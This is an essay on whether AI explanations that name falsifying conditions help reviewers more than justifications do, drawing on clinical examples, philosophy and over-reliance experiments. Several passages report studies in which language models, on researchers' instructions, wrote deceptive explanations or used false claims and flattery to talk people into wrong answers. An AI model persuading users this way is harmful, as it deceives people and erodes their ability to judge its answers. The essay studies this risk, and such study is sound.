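# Explanations that say what would show an AI's answer wrong, compared with explanations that justify it

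## How does saying what would prove an answer wrong differ from justifying it?

When an AI system helps with a decision, a person usually has the final say. A doctor, for example, decides whether to act on a suggested diagnosis. Researchers study how well this person, the *reviewer*, tells the system's right answers from its wrong ones, and whether explanations help. Most explanations are *justifications*, which give reasons to believe the answer. An explanation could instead give a *falsifying condition*, a fact or test result that would show the answer to be wrong if found. This gives the reviewer something to look for.

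Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department sweating and with chest pain. His first electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) looks normal, and so does a first blood test for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. An AI system reads the chart and answers that the pain is muscular. The doctor on duty reviews this answer. She could send home a man who is having a heart attack if she wrongly accepts it, or keep a man with a sore chest wall on a monitor overnight if she wrongly rejects it.

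### Four explanations of one answer

The system could print any of these next to the word "muscular":

- Justification: "It hurts when you press on the chest."
- Counterfactual explanation: "If the ECG had shown ST elevation, the system would have answered 'heart attack'." (ST elevation is a change in one part of the ECG trace, typical of a blocked heart artery.)
- Two-sided explanation: "For: it hurts when pressed. Against: the patient is sweating."
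- Falsifying condition: "If troponin is raised three hours from now, this answer is wrong."

The justification is true and gives decent evidence against a heart attack. *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* (Raat, Nees and Vaes, 2024) pooled 24 studies covering about 73,000 patients. Its estimates for this sign, based on five of those studies, imply that pressing the chest hurts in about 10% of people having a heart attack and about 27% of people who aren't. Tenderness therefore multiplies the odds of a heart attack by roughly 0.39 (with a wide interval, 0.2 to 0.68), which would lower a 10% chance to about 4%. But about one in ten heart-attack patients also has this tenderness, and the system could give the same justification for each of them.

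Sweating, by contrast, makes a heart attack more likely. Raat and colleagues found it in 47% of heart-attack patients and 14% of the others, which multiplies the odds by about 3.6. Assuming the two signs are independent (the meta-analysis pooled each one separately), together they would multiply the odds by 1.4 and raise the doctor's estimate from 10% to 13%. The two-sided explanation is more honest than the justification alone, but it leaves her estimate close to where it started, and she faces the same decision. If the system had shown only the sweating, it would have given a *counter-explanation*, which contains only reasons why the answer may be wrong.

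The falsifying condition gives her a test to order. The delay matters because ECG and troponin are both insensitive when a patient first arrives, as *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* notes, so the two normal results on the chart rule out little. Three hours is relatively slow. American and European guidelines allow a second sample after one, two or three hours, according to *Optimizing the Clinical Use of High-Sensitivity Troponin Assays*, and Brazil's chest-pain guideline, the *Diretriz Brasileira de Atendimento à Dor Torácica na Unidade de Emergência* (2025), reserves the three-hour version for hospitals that can't manage the faster ones.

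A raised troponin would usually show the answer "muscular" wrong, but not always. A level above the 99th percentile of the reference range means injury to heart muscle, but Koike, Niida and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advances in Diagnosis and Therapeutic Guidance for Acute Coronary Syndrome* that chronic kidney disease or stable heart failure can keep troponin above that line indefinitely. A patient with either condition could therefore have a high reading and a pulled muscle. The evidence against "muscular" is a change in the level, which for one common assay means a rise of more than 7 nanograms per litre from a normal start. Even among patients whom the one-hour protocol places in its "rule-in" group, only 70–75% turn out to be having a heart attack. Some of the rest have other heart trouble, which would usually make "muscular" wrong as well.

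A rise in troponin at the second reading is strong evidence that the answer is wrong. If troponin doesn't rise, the answer has only passed a test it could have failed. That doesn't prove it right, because troponin may stay within normal limits in unstable angina, even though the heart muscle is short of blood.

### Conditions on the model and conditions on the world

The counterfactual explanation and the falsifying condition are about different things, although both are "if" sentences that mention a medical finding and a different verdict.

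If *f* is the system and *x* is the chart it read, a counterfactual explanation has the form *f*(*x*′) = "heart attack", where *x*′ is an altered version of the chart. This describes the system rather than the patient, and anyone can check it by running the system on the altered chart. A falsifying condition has the form "if *E*, then this answer is false", where *E* is something one might observe in the patient. Checking whether *E* holds requires examining the patient, for example with a blood test. Whether the condition is true doesn't depend on who or what made the diagnosis.

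A counterfactual can therefore be accurate even when the system's answer is wrong. Early in a heart attack, the ECG may not yet show ST elevation, as Koike and colleagues point out. It can be true that this system would have answered "heart attack" given ST elevation, even though the patient has a blocked artery and a normal trace. Or imagine a badly built system whose answer depends on which entrance the patient used. The statement "Had he come in by the east door, the system would have answered 'heart attack'" might be accurate. The doctor would learn from it that the system is broken, but nothing about the patient's heart.

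Strictly, "I would change my answer if troponin came back raised" is a prediction about the system's behaviour, although it sounds like a condition that would prove the answer wrong. The system might keep answering "muscular" even when given the raised result. The prediction would then be false, and the answer would still be wrong.

The conditions that would change a system's answer can differ from those that would show the answer is wrong. This happens when the system has misjudged what a finding means, which is a case where the reviewer needs help. In a good system the two tend to match, because a system that has learned what heart attacks look like will change its answer on findings that really do indicate one.

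*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws a closely related distinction between explanations that describe how a model reached its answer and explanations that let a person establish whether the answer is correct, a property the paper calls *verifiability*. On its account, a *faithful* explanation, one that reports what determined the model's output, may be very useful for debugging but of little use for deciding a single case. An unfaithful explanation could still help a reviewer decide the case if it let them check the answer. A falsifying condition is verifiable in this sense to the extent that someone can carry out the test.

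### Popper, Toulmin and Pollock

Philosophers, most famously Karl Popper, worked out most of the underlying ideas well before anyone applied them to software. In *Science*, a lecture looking back on his own work, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler easily explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to think this ease was the theory's weakness. A man who pushes a child into the water and a man who dies trying to save one both fit Adler's theory and Freud's. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that starlight passing near the sun would bend, and a photograph taken during an eclipse could have shown that it didn't.

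Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them, and that they should count only when they come from a prediction that might have failed. "The more a theory forbids, the better it is," he wrote. Similarly, the chest-pain chart contains evidence for either verdict, tenderness for "muscular" and sweating for "heart attack", so a fluent system can justify whichever one it has produced. The troponin sentence instead names a result that would prove the verdict wrong. Naming that result in advance also makes it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction afterward, as Popper complained some theorists did.

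Popper's idea only partly fits this case. He wanted to separate science from pseudo-science and said explicitly that he wasn't asking when a theory is true, whereas the doctor wants to know whether this answer is true. He also thought some theories were more testable than others, and saying what would prove an answer wrong can be nearly useless if the test would rarely expose an error (its *severity* is low).

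In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin thought that premises and a conclusion were too few parts to describe how people defend claims in everyday argument. He separated the claim from the data offered for it and from the *warrant*, the general rule that allows the step from the data to the claim. Most warrants hold only "presumably", so he added *rebuttals* for the exceptions. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalized American. The doctor's case has the same structure. The chest hurts when pressed, and pain that pressing reproduces generally comes from the chest wall, so presumably the pain is muscular, unless troponin rises.

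Toulmin also saw that ruling out an exception differs from supplying data. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) quotes him as saying that Harry's birth in Bermuda establishes a presumption, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only helps to confirm it by setting one rebuttal aside. A normal second troponin likewise helps to confirm a pulled muscle by setting a rebuttal aside, but nobody would diagnose a pulled muscle from that result alone.

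John Pollock then divided the exceptions, which he called *defeaters*, into two kinds. A defeater is a reason that, if it holds, removes or weakens the support for a claim. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates both kinds with swans. An ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white. His report is a *rebutting* defeater for the belief that all swans are white, because it is a reason to think the belief false. Then a reliable friend, Simon, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is an *undercutting* defeater, because it is a reason to doubt that Herbert's report supports its conclusion. It is not a reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert might have been right by accident.

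A rise in troponin would be a rebutting defeater for "muscular". If the man instead mentions that he bruised his ribs last week, the justification fails, because his chest would hurt under pressure whatever was causing today's pain. The bruise is an undercutting defeater. It leaves the answer unsupported but doesn't show it to be wrong, since it doesn't suggest a heart attack. Only rebutting defeaters are strictly falsifying conditions, though both kinds would be useful to a reviewer. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the raised troponin turns out to be an old, steady elevation from kidney disease, that undercuts the rebuttal and makes the original answer tenable again, much as Simon's warning restores the belief about white swans.

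Marchal, Chan and colleagues apply these ideas to AI systems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a March 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research. They argue that agents that pursue knowledge with little human input and shape what people believe should show competence, falsifiability and honest intellectual conduct before anyone trusts them. To be falsifiable, an agent should make claims in a form that someone could prove wrong. On request, it should report how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources and how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence. It should also "explicitly state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold". The researchers compare the result to the methods section of a scientific paper. They ask for falsifiability partly because, once agents know more than people do in some field, people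 can no longer grade the answers directly and must instead judge qualities such as testability.

Marchal and her co-authors make an argument about what agents ought to do, but they did not test whether these statements would help reviewers make better decisions. Their proposal also does not distinguish conditions that would change the agent's answer from conditions that would show the answer is wrong. The weight an agent gave to evidence is a fact about the agent, but "would no longer hold" could mean either that the agent would withdraw the conclusion or that the conclusion would be false. An agent could comply by listing the inputs that would change its output, and a reviewer might mistake that list for tests of whether the answer is correct.

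### Measuring whether a reviewer relies on the right answers

To compare kinds of explanation, researchers need to score what reviewers do. Each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Doctor accepts "muscular" | Doctor rejects "muscular" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance: he goes home with a sore muscle | Under-reliance: he stays for needless monitoring |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance: he goes home with a heart attack | Appropriate reliance: she keeps investigating |

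*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one, and *appropriate reliance* is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that scored reliance in roughly this way, and explained why two simpler measures are inadequate.

One way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people how much they trust the system. Their ratings measure an attitude and don't show which answers they accepted. People can trust a system a great deal merely because it tends to agree with them, and they can distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

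The other is to count how often people go along with the AI, which eight of the 22 experiments did. Suppose the system answers 100 chest-pain cases and gets 80 right. One doctor accepts all 80 right answers and none of the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, but the first makes no mistakes, while the second accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate and so does no better than chance at telling them apart. The doctors differ in *discrimination*, which is how well a reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones, apart from how readily she accepts outputs in general. An explanation that made every doctor more likely to accept any answer would reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so a study that reported only one of the two could make the explanation look helpful or harmful, depending on which it reported.

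Final accuracy, the most common measure in the review, has a similar flaw. If doctors alone would get 70 of these cases right and the AI gets 80 right, an explanation that persuaded them to accept every AI answer would raise their score to 80 without helping them catch any of its errors. Fok raises this concern about a group of studies in which the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised.

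People can also agree with an AI by coincidence. If the doctor already thought "muscular" before she looked at the screen, her acceptance is little evidence that she relied on the AI. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore had people decide first, see the AI's answer and then decide again, which allows two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

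A more basic objection to the four cells is that they grade decisions by outcome. Fok describes two identical loan applications with identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Scored by outcome, following the advice was appropriate once and inappropriate once, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok prefers to ask whether the reviewer deferred when the AI could be *expected* to do better. That seems right for judging an individual doctor, who may have done everything properly and still sent home a man with unstable angina. The distinction matters less when an experiment randomly assigns people to different explanations, because bad luck should then affect each group about equally.

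In these cells, rejecting a wrong answer also counts as fully correct, whatever the reviewer puts in its place. Fok imagines two people who can both tell perfectly when an AI is right, but who are 80% and 50% accurate on their own. With an AI that is right only 10% of the time, they end up 82% and 55% accurate, though they rely on it equally well. Falsifying conditions have the same gap, because they can show that an answer is wrong without giving the right one. If the second troponin comes back raised, the doctor knows that "muscular" is probably wrong, but she still has to find out whether the man is having a heart attack, an arrhythmia or something else.

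## Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Explanations often make people accept wrong answers, especially when readers know too little about the subject to judge the answer themselves. In several experiments, a justification made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and they got no better at telling when to follow it. Doctors seem harder to mislead, though the main experiment on them was a poor test of this.

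### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Early studies of explanations tended to pair people with AI systems much more accurate than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites one such study, in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. They were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with help from an AI that scored 87%. People can become more accurate just by agreeing with such an AI, so Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well.

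The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, kept about 100 in each condition. Each participant classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and it was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw a justification. For the reviews, the words that counted toward the AI's answer were highlighted. No software at the time could produce decent explanations of LSAT answers, so the researchers condensed explanations of the right options from a preparation book and wrote supporting arguments for the wrong options in the same style.

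Adding a justification didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with a justification as well. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw a justification were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these changes largely offset each other in the averages.

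Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who had seen its justification did about 5% better than people who had seen only its confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and participants learned the correct answer after every review, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of the LSAT participants.

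One condition gave reasons for the AI's two likeliest answers, making it an early test of two-sided explanations. In a pilot study on beer reviews, it led to less over-reliance than a justification alone. In the main study, people who saw both sides agreed less often with the AI on the half of its answers where its confidence was lower. In each set of reviews, that half included seven of the AI's eight mistakes. Still, the overall accuracy of people who saw both sides didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw only a justification. One likely reason is that the AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews in the low-confidence half, so someone equally wary of all 25 would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

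The AI was wrong about only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, so quirks of those items could have shaped these results, even with 100 people per condition.

### Length, sources and deception

Chatbots now justify their own answers, usually in fluent paragraphs. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. The questions were academic multiple-choice problems or trivia, and most participants lacked the expertise to answer the academic ones unaided. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which have all since been superseded. They were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers had chosen questions that covered the models' whole range of confidence.

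People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. The researchers then had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more likely to be right.

Matching a justification's wording to the model's confidence could also help people judge its answers. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these track its accuracy fairly well, but users don't normally see them. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the certainty of the wording to these probabilities, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment compared explanations only with each other, so it doesn't show what happens when an answer comes with none.

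In an experiment presented in 2025, Kim and colleagues gave people correct and incorrect chatbot answers, with or without explanations and with or without sources. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin summarize the results in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People also thought more highly of answers with explanations and asked fewer follow-up questions about them. They relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot cited sources or when its response contained noticeable inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

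An inconsistency is a flaw in an explanation, but it helps the reader, because even someone who knows nothing about the subject can notice that two contradictory statements can't both be true. Danry and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*. They showed people true and false news headlines with an AI system's verdict on each. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong and came with explanations written to support them. These deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than a wrong verdict with no explanation. They were less persuasive when the argument was logically invalid. Readers could apparently notice bad logic without knowing whether the headline was true, but that wouldn't protect them from a valid argument built on a false premise.

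### Lay people judging moles

The most detailed evidence on justifications written by a language model comes from a study using skin images. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The main figures are the same in both versions, judging by Digital Health Insights' account of the published one, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

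The lay participants looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, which is a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, once with the AI's help and once without. The AI, an image classifier, was right about exactly ten of the 12. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to see one of four things:

- The AI's prediction and its confidence.
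- The prediction plus a heat map of the areas that had most influenced it.
- The prediction plus similar images with the same diagnosis.
- The prediction plus a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images.

GPT-4V wasn't making the diagnosis. It wrote a case for whatever the classifier had predicted, so its explanations were justifications in the purest sense.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with decisions made without the AI.

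| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. There were only two possible diagnoses, so any change in accuracy on these images was also a change in how often people agreed with the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation made people 4.8 points more likely to agree with a right prediction and 6.5 points more likely to agree with a wrong one. It reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance, as one would expect if it made people readier to accept any prediction. After adjusting for age, experience and other differences between participants,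 Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong at 4.8 points rather than 6.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 9.3. It is therefore fairly clear that written explanations increased over-reliance, but not by how much.

In every group, wrong predictions changed accuracy more than right ones did. People were about 70% accurate before they saw any prediction, so they already agreed with most of the right ones and had less room to improve. The larger effect of wrong predictions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the arguments for them were more persuasive.

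Written explanations still did better overall than the bare prediction because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, that advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's authors, told MIT's news office that lay users did better because they relied more on the models, which happened to be very good (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). By the same reasoning, justifications will look more helpful as AI systems improve, even if people are no better at catching the errors that remain.

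Overall accuracy also gives every error equal weight. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from recognizing harmless moles, which spares people a needless appointment, but mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole could be fatal.

The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there. More often, they cited standard warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier mistook a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole that looks irregular, for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation pointed out, among other things, that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Like the chest-pain patient's tenderness, this observation may be accurate but also fits the other diagnosis. A lay person has no way of knowing how often harmless moles are asymmetrical.

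People also seemed insensitive to the quality of the explanations they read. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI's prediction was right, written explanations that the dermatologists rated as poor still led to better results than poor heat maps (by 11.7 points) or poor sets of similar images (by 9.2 points). The poor written explanations helped only because the prediction was right. When the prediction was wrong, written explanations also weakened the match between people's confidence and whether they were correct.

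### Why physicians responded differently

The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of various skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma, and typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, and its predictions raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points.

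Wrong predictions barely changed participants' accuracy, regardless of the explanation given. Written explanations helped participants least. Accuracy rose 17.7 points with a written explanation and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, though this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the same explanations to form an opinion. This is plausible, and one other result supports it. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. They may have used the text to judge how sure to be, even though it didn't improve their diagnoses.

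However, the physicians started out right about only one case in nine, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have over-relied on the AI, but her accuracy would have stayed the same. The lay participants started at about 70% accuracy, so any tendency to follow bad advice showed up in their scores.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of "deferential" participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But the researchers counted people as deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. A student who ignored the AI completely would also be counted if he couldn't diagnose those few cases himself. The measure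 therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge, and students know less than physicians.

The same problem affects another finding, that deferential lay people were less accurate than others before they saw the AI's predictions (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may well be right, but people who are bad at the task are more likely to misjudge both images the AI got wrong, whether or not they listen to it.

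### Seeing the AI's answer first

About half of the lay people and about half of the physicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's prediction from the start, then reconsidered each case with the prediction hidden. The order made no detectable difference to second-round accuracy in either group.

People may have deferred more when the AI went first. Among lay people, the share who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, though this wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who read written explanations. Xu told Columbia DBMI that written explanations "produced particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw them first. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so 19 points is roughly four people.

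Asking reviewers to commit to an answer first is still a sensible precaution. It didn't reduce accuracy here, and in Xu's account, physicians resist bad explanations because they can compare the AI's diagnosis with their own. Physicians who read a persuasive case for melanoma before looking closely at the mole may start to see the irregular border the explanation describes.

### Chatbots that argue for wrong answers

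The skin experiments tested a single block of text, but a chatbot can also answer objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported four experiments in which people discussed problems with an AI assistant and then reconsidered their answers.

Students first answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and got 49% right, about what guessing would give. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, which the student had felt unsure about, it always disagreed with the student.

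In the first experiment, 123 students found out after each conversation whether their final answer was correct. An assistant that had been right on the first four questions persuaded 95% of them on the fifth, and one that had been wrong on all four persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and the assistant's record made almost no difference. The accurate assistant persuaded 90% and the inaccurate one 89%.

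The third experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of reasons. For each of the 420 students, the last question was now the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always gave the wrong answer. Half of the students had a conversation in which it argued for that answer, while the rest saw only a one-line message stating it. The table gives the percentage who switched to the wrong answer.

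| Assistant's record | Conversation | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback: always right | 67% | 25% |
| With feedback: always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| Without feedback: always right | 38% | 19% |
| Without feedback: always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation with the assistant, compared with 17% of those who saw only its answer. Feedback protected students from an assistant that was always wrong, but made them more likely to accept the first error of one that had been reliable. Students who had watched it be right four times accepted that error 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who hadn't received feedback. An assistant that is usually right and occasionally wrong is the more realistic case.

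In these conversations, the assistant had more ways to persuade people than it would in an ordinary explanation. It was trying to win, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The figures therefore show how far a model can mislead people with reasons when it tries to, and an honest but mistaken model would probably mislead them less.

The experiment also provides some of the better evidence that reasons can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the first four questions, students without feedback accepted a correct answer 81% of the time after a conversation and a wrong one 48% of the time. With bare answers, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversations led students to accept more wrong answers, but increased acceptance of correct ones by far more, so acceptance depended more on whether the answer was correct. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis,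 and each student heard either only true claims or only false ones on these questions, so the result needs replication.

The assistant was more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong on questions students had felt sure about, but not on the final questions of the first two experiments, which they had felt unsure about. In the first experiment, it was, if anything, slightly more persuasive when it was wrong (82%) than when it was right (76%). A student who remembers no relevant physics has nothing to check an argument against, and can judge only whether it sounds good.

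In the fourth experiment, paid online participants replaced the students, and some of the advisers were people rather than an AI. Human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The AI's smaller gap might mean that it was better than people at making a false claim convincing, but the difference between the gaps wasn't statistically significant.

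### Null results, and who is misled

Many experiments have found that explanations make no difference overall. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, all on systems from before the current generation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. These losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to these results.

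This is compatible with the harm that Bansal and colleagues found. A justification that helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong may have no net effect on accuracy, as happened with the beer reviews. A null result for overall accuracy could mean either that people ignored the explanations or that two large effects canceled out. Telling these apart requires separate results for the AI's right and wrong answers.

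In studies that report results separately for people without relevant expertise, the harm is clearest in that group, on questions they can't easily settle themselves. Examples include questions about moles, LSAT problems and physics puzzles. The harm was absent for book reviews, where people could see the AI's mistakes by reading the text. Personality may also matter. Jones's participants who scored highest on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting persuasion, which fits earlier work on the same trait that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

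Specialists may benefit from explanations. In a 2025 eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant but uneven, since 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists could compare an explanation with their years of training, but if the AI was more accurate than they were, they may have gained by agreeing with it more often rather than by catching its mistakes.

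## Why can a justification persuade without informing?

An explanation can make a reviewer more willing to accept any answer, or it can help her tell right answers from wrong ones. Either change may raise her accuracy, but only the second shows that the explanation gave her useful information about the answer. Researchers can measure each change with signal-detection theory, a standard way of studying how people pick faint signals out of noise.

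### Measuring readiness and discrimination separately

Suppose each answer leaves the reviewer with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but some wrong ones look good too, and she accepts whatever passes her threshold. Her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers leave, in units of their spread. Her criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models act, gives the usual formulas. For a reviewer they become:

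d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means she accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means she leans toward accepting answers, and a positive c means she leans toward rejecting them.

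In the invented example below, a reviewer starts out accepting 60% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. A justification raises both figures by 15 points. The last column shows an explanation that instead makes her accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

| | No explanation | Justification | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 45% | 60% | 30% |
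| d′ | 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| c | −0.06 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 59% | 68% | 74% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 57.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 30% of the time | 56.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% |

The justification barely changes d′ but shifts c a lot, and the effect on the reviewer's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If acceptance of right answers rises by *a* points and acceptance of wrong ones by *b*, and the AI is right a fraction *p* of the time, accuracy changes by *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*. When *a* and *b* are equal, accuracy rises if the AI is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less often.

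An accuracy gain alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is informative. When the AI is right 80% of the time, the justification raises the reviewer's accuracy by nine points, almost entirely because the reviewer trusts a good system more. The reviewer would score 80% by accepting every answer unread, which is higher than the reviewer's score even with the informative explanation.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, fake videos, online reviews and other subjects. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates imply a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were also reluctant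 to take advice of either kind once they had formed their own view.

Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 experimental conditions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected either discrimination (d′) or people's readiness to accept advice. Their calculations also show that better discrimination and greater readiness to accept could easily look alike in an accuracy score. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, participants could have become much more accurate by accepting more of its advice, without discriminating any better.

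### A case for almost any answer

A justification is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the system would have been less likely to produce it if the answer were wrong. In Bayesian terms, a reviewer should multiply her odds that the answer is right by the probability of seeing the justification if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. If the system can write an equally good case either way, that ratio is 1 and her odds should stay the same. If she still treats a good case as a sign that the answer is right, she will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

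Justifications can also contain facts that the reviewer didn't know and that may be real evidence, but the system chooses which facts to include. In the chest-pain case, a justification that mentioned the tenderness but not the sweating would be true but would still move the doctor's estimate in the wrong direction.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how far such one-sided cases sway people on matters of common sense, where readers presumably know as much as the model. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about everyday knowledge. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote cases for and against both the right answer and one wrong answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for the bedroom by saying that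 it is private, and against it by saying that people in many households share one.

Online participants then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives their average ratings.

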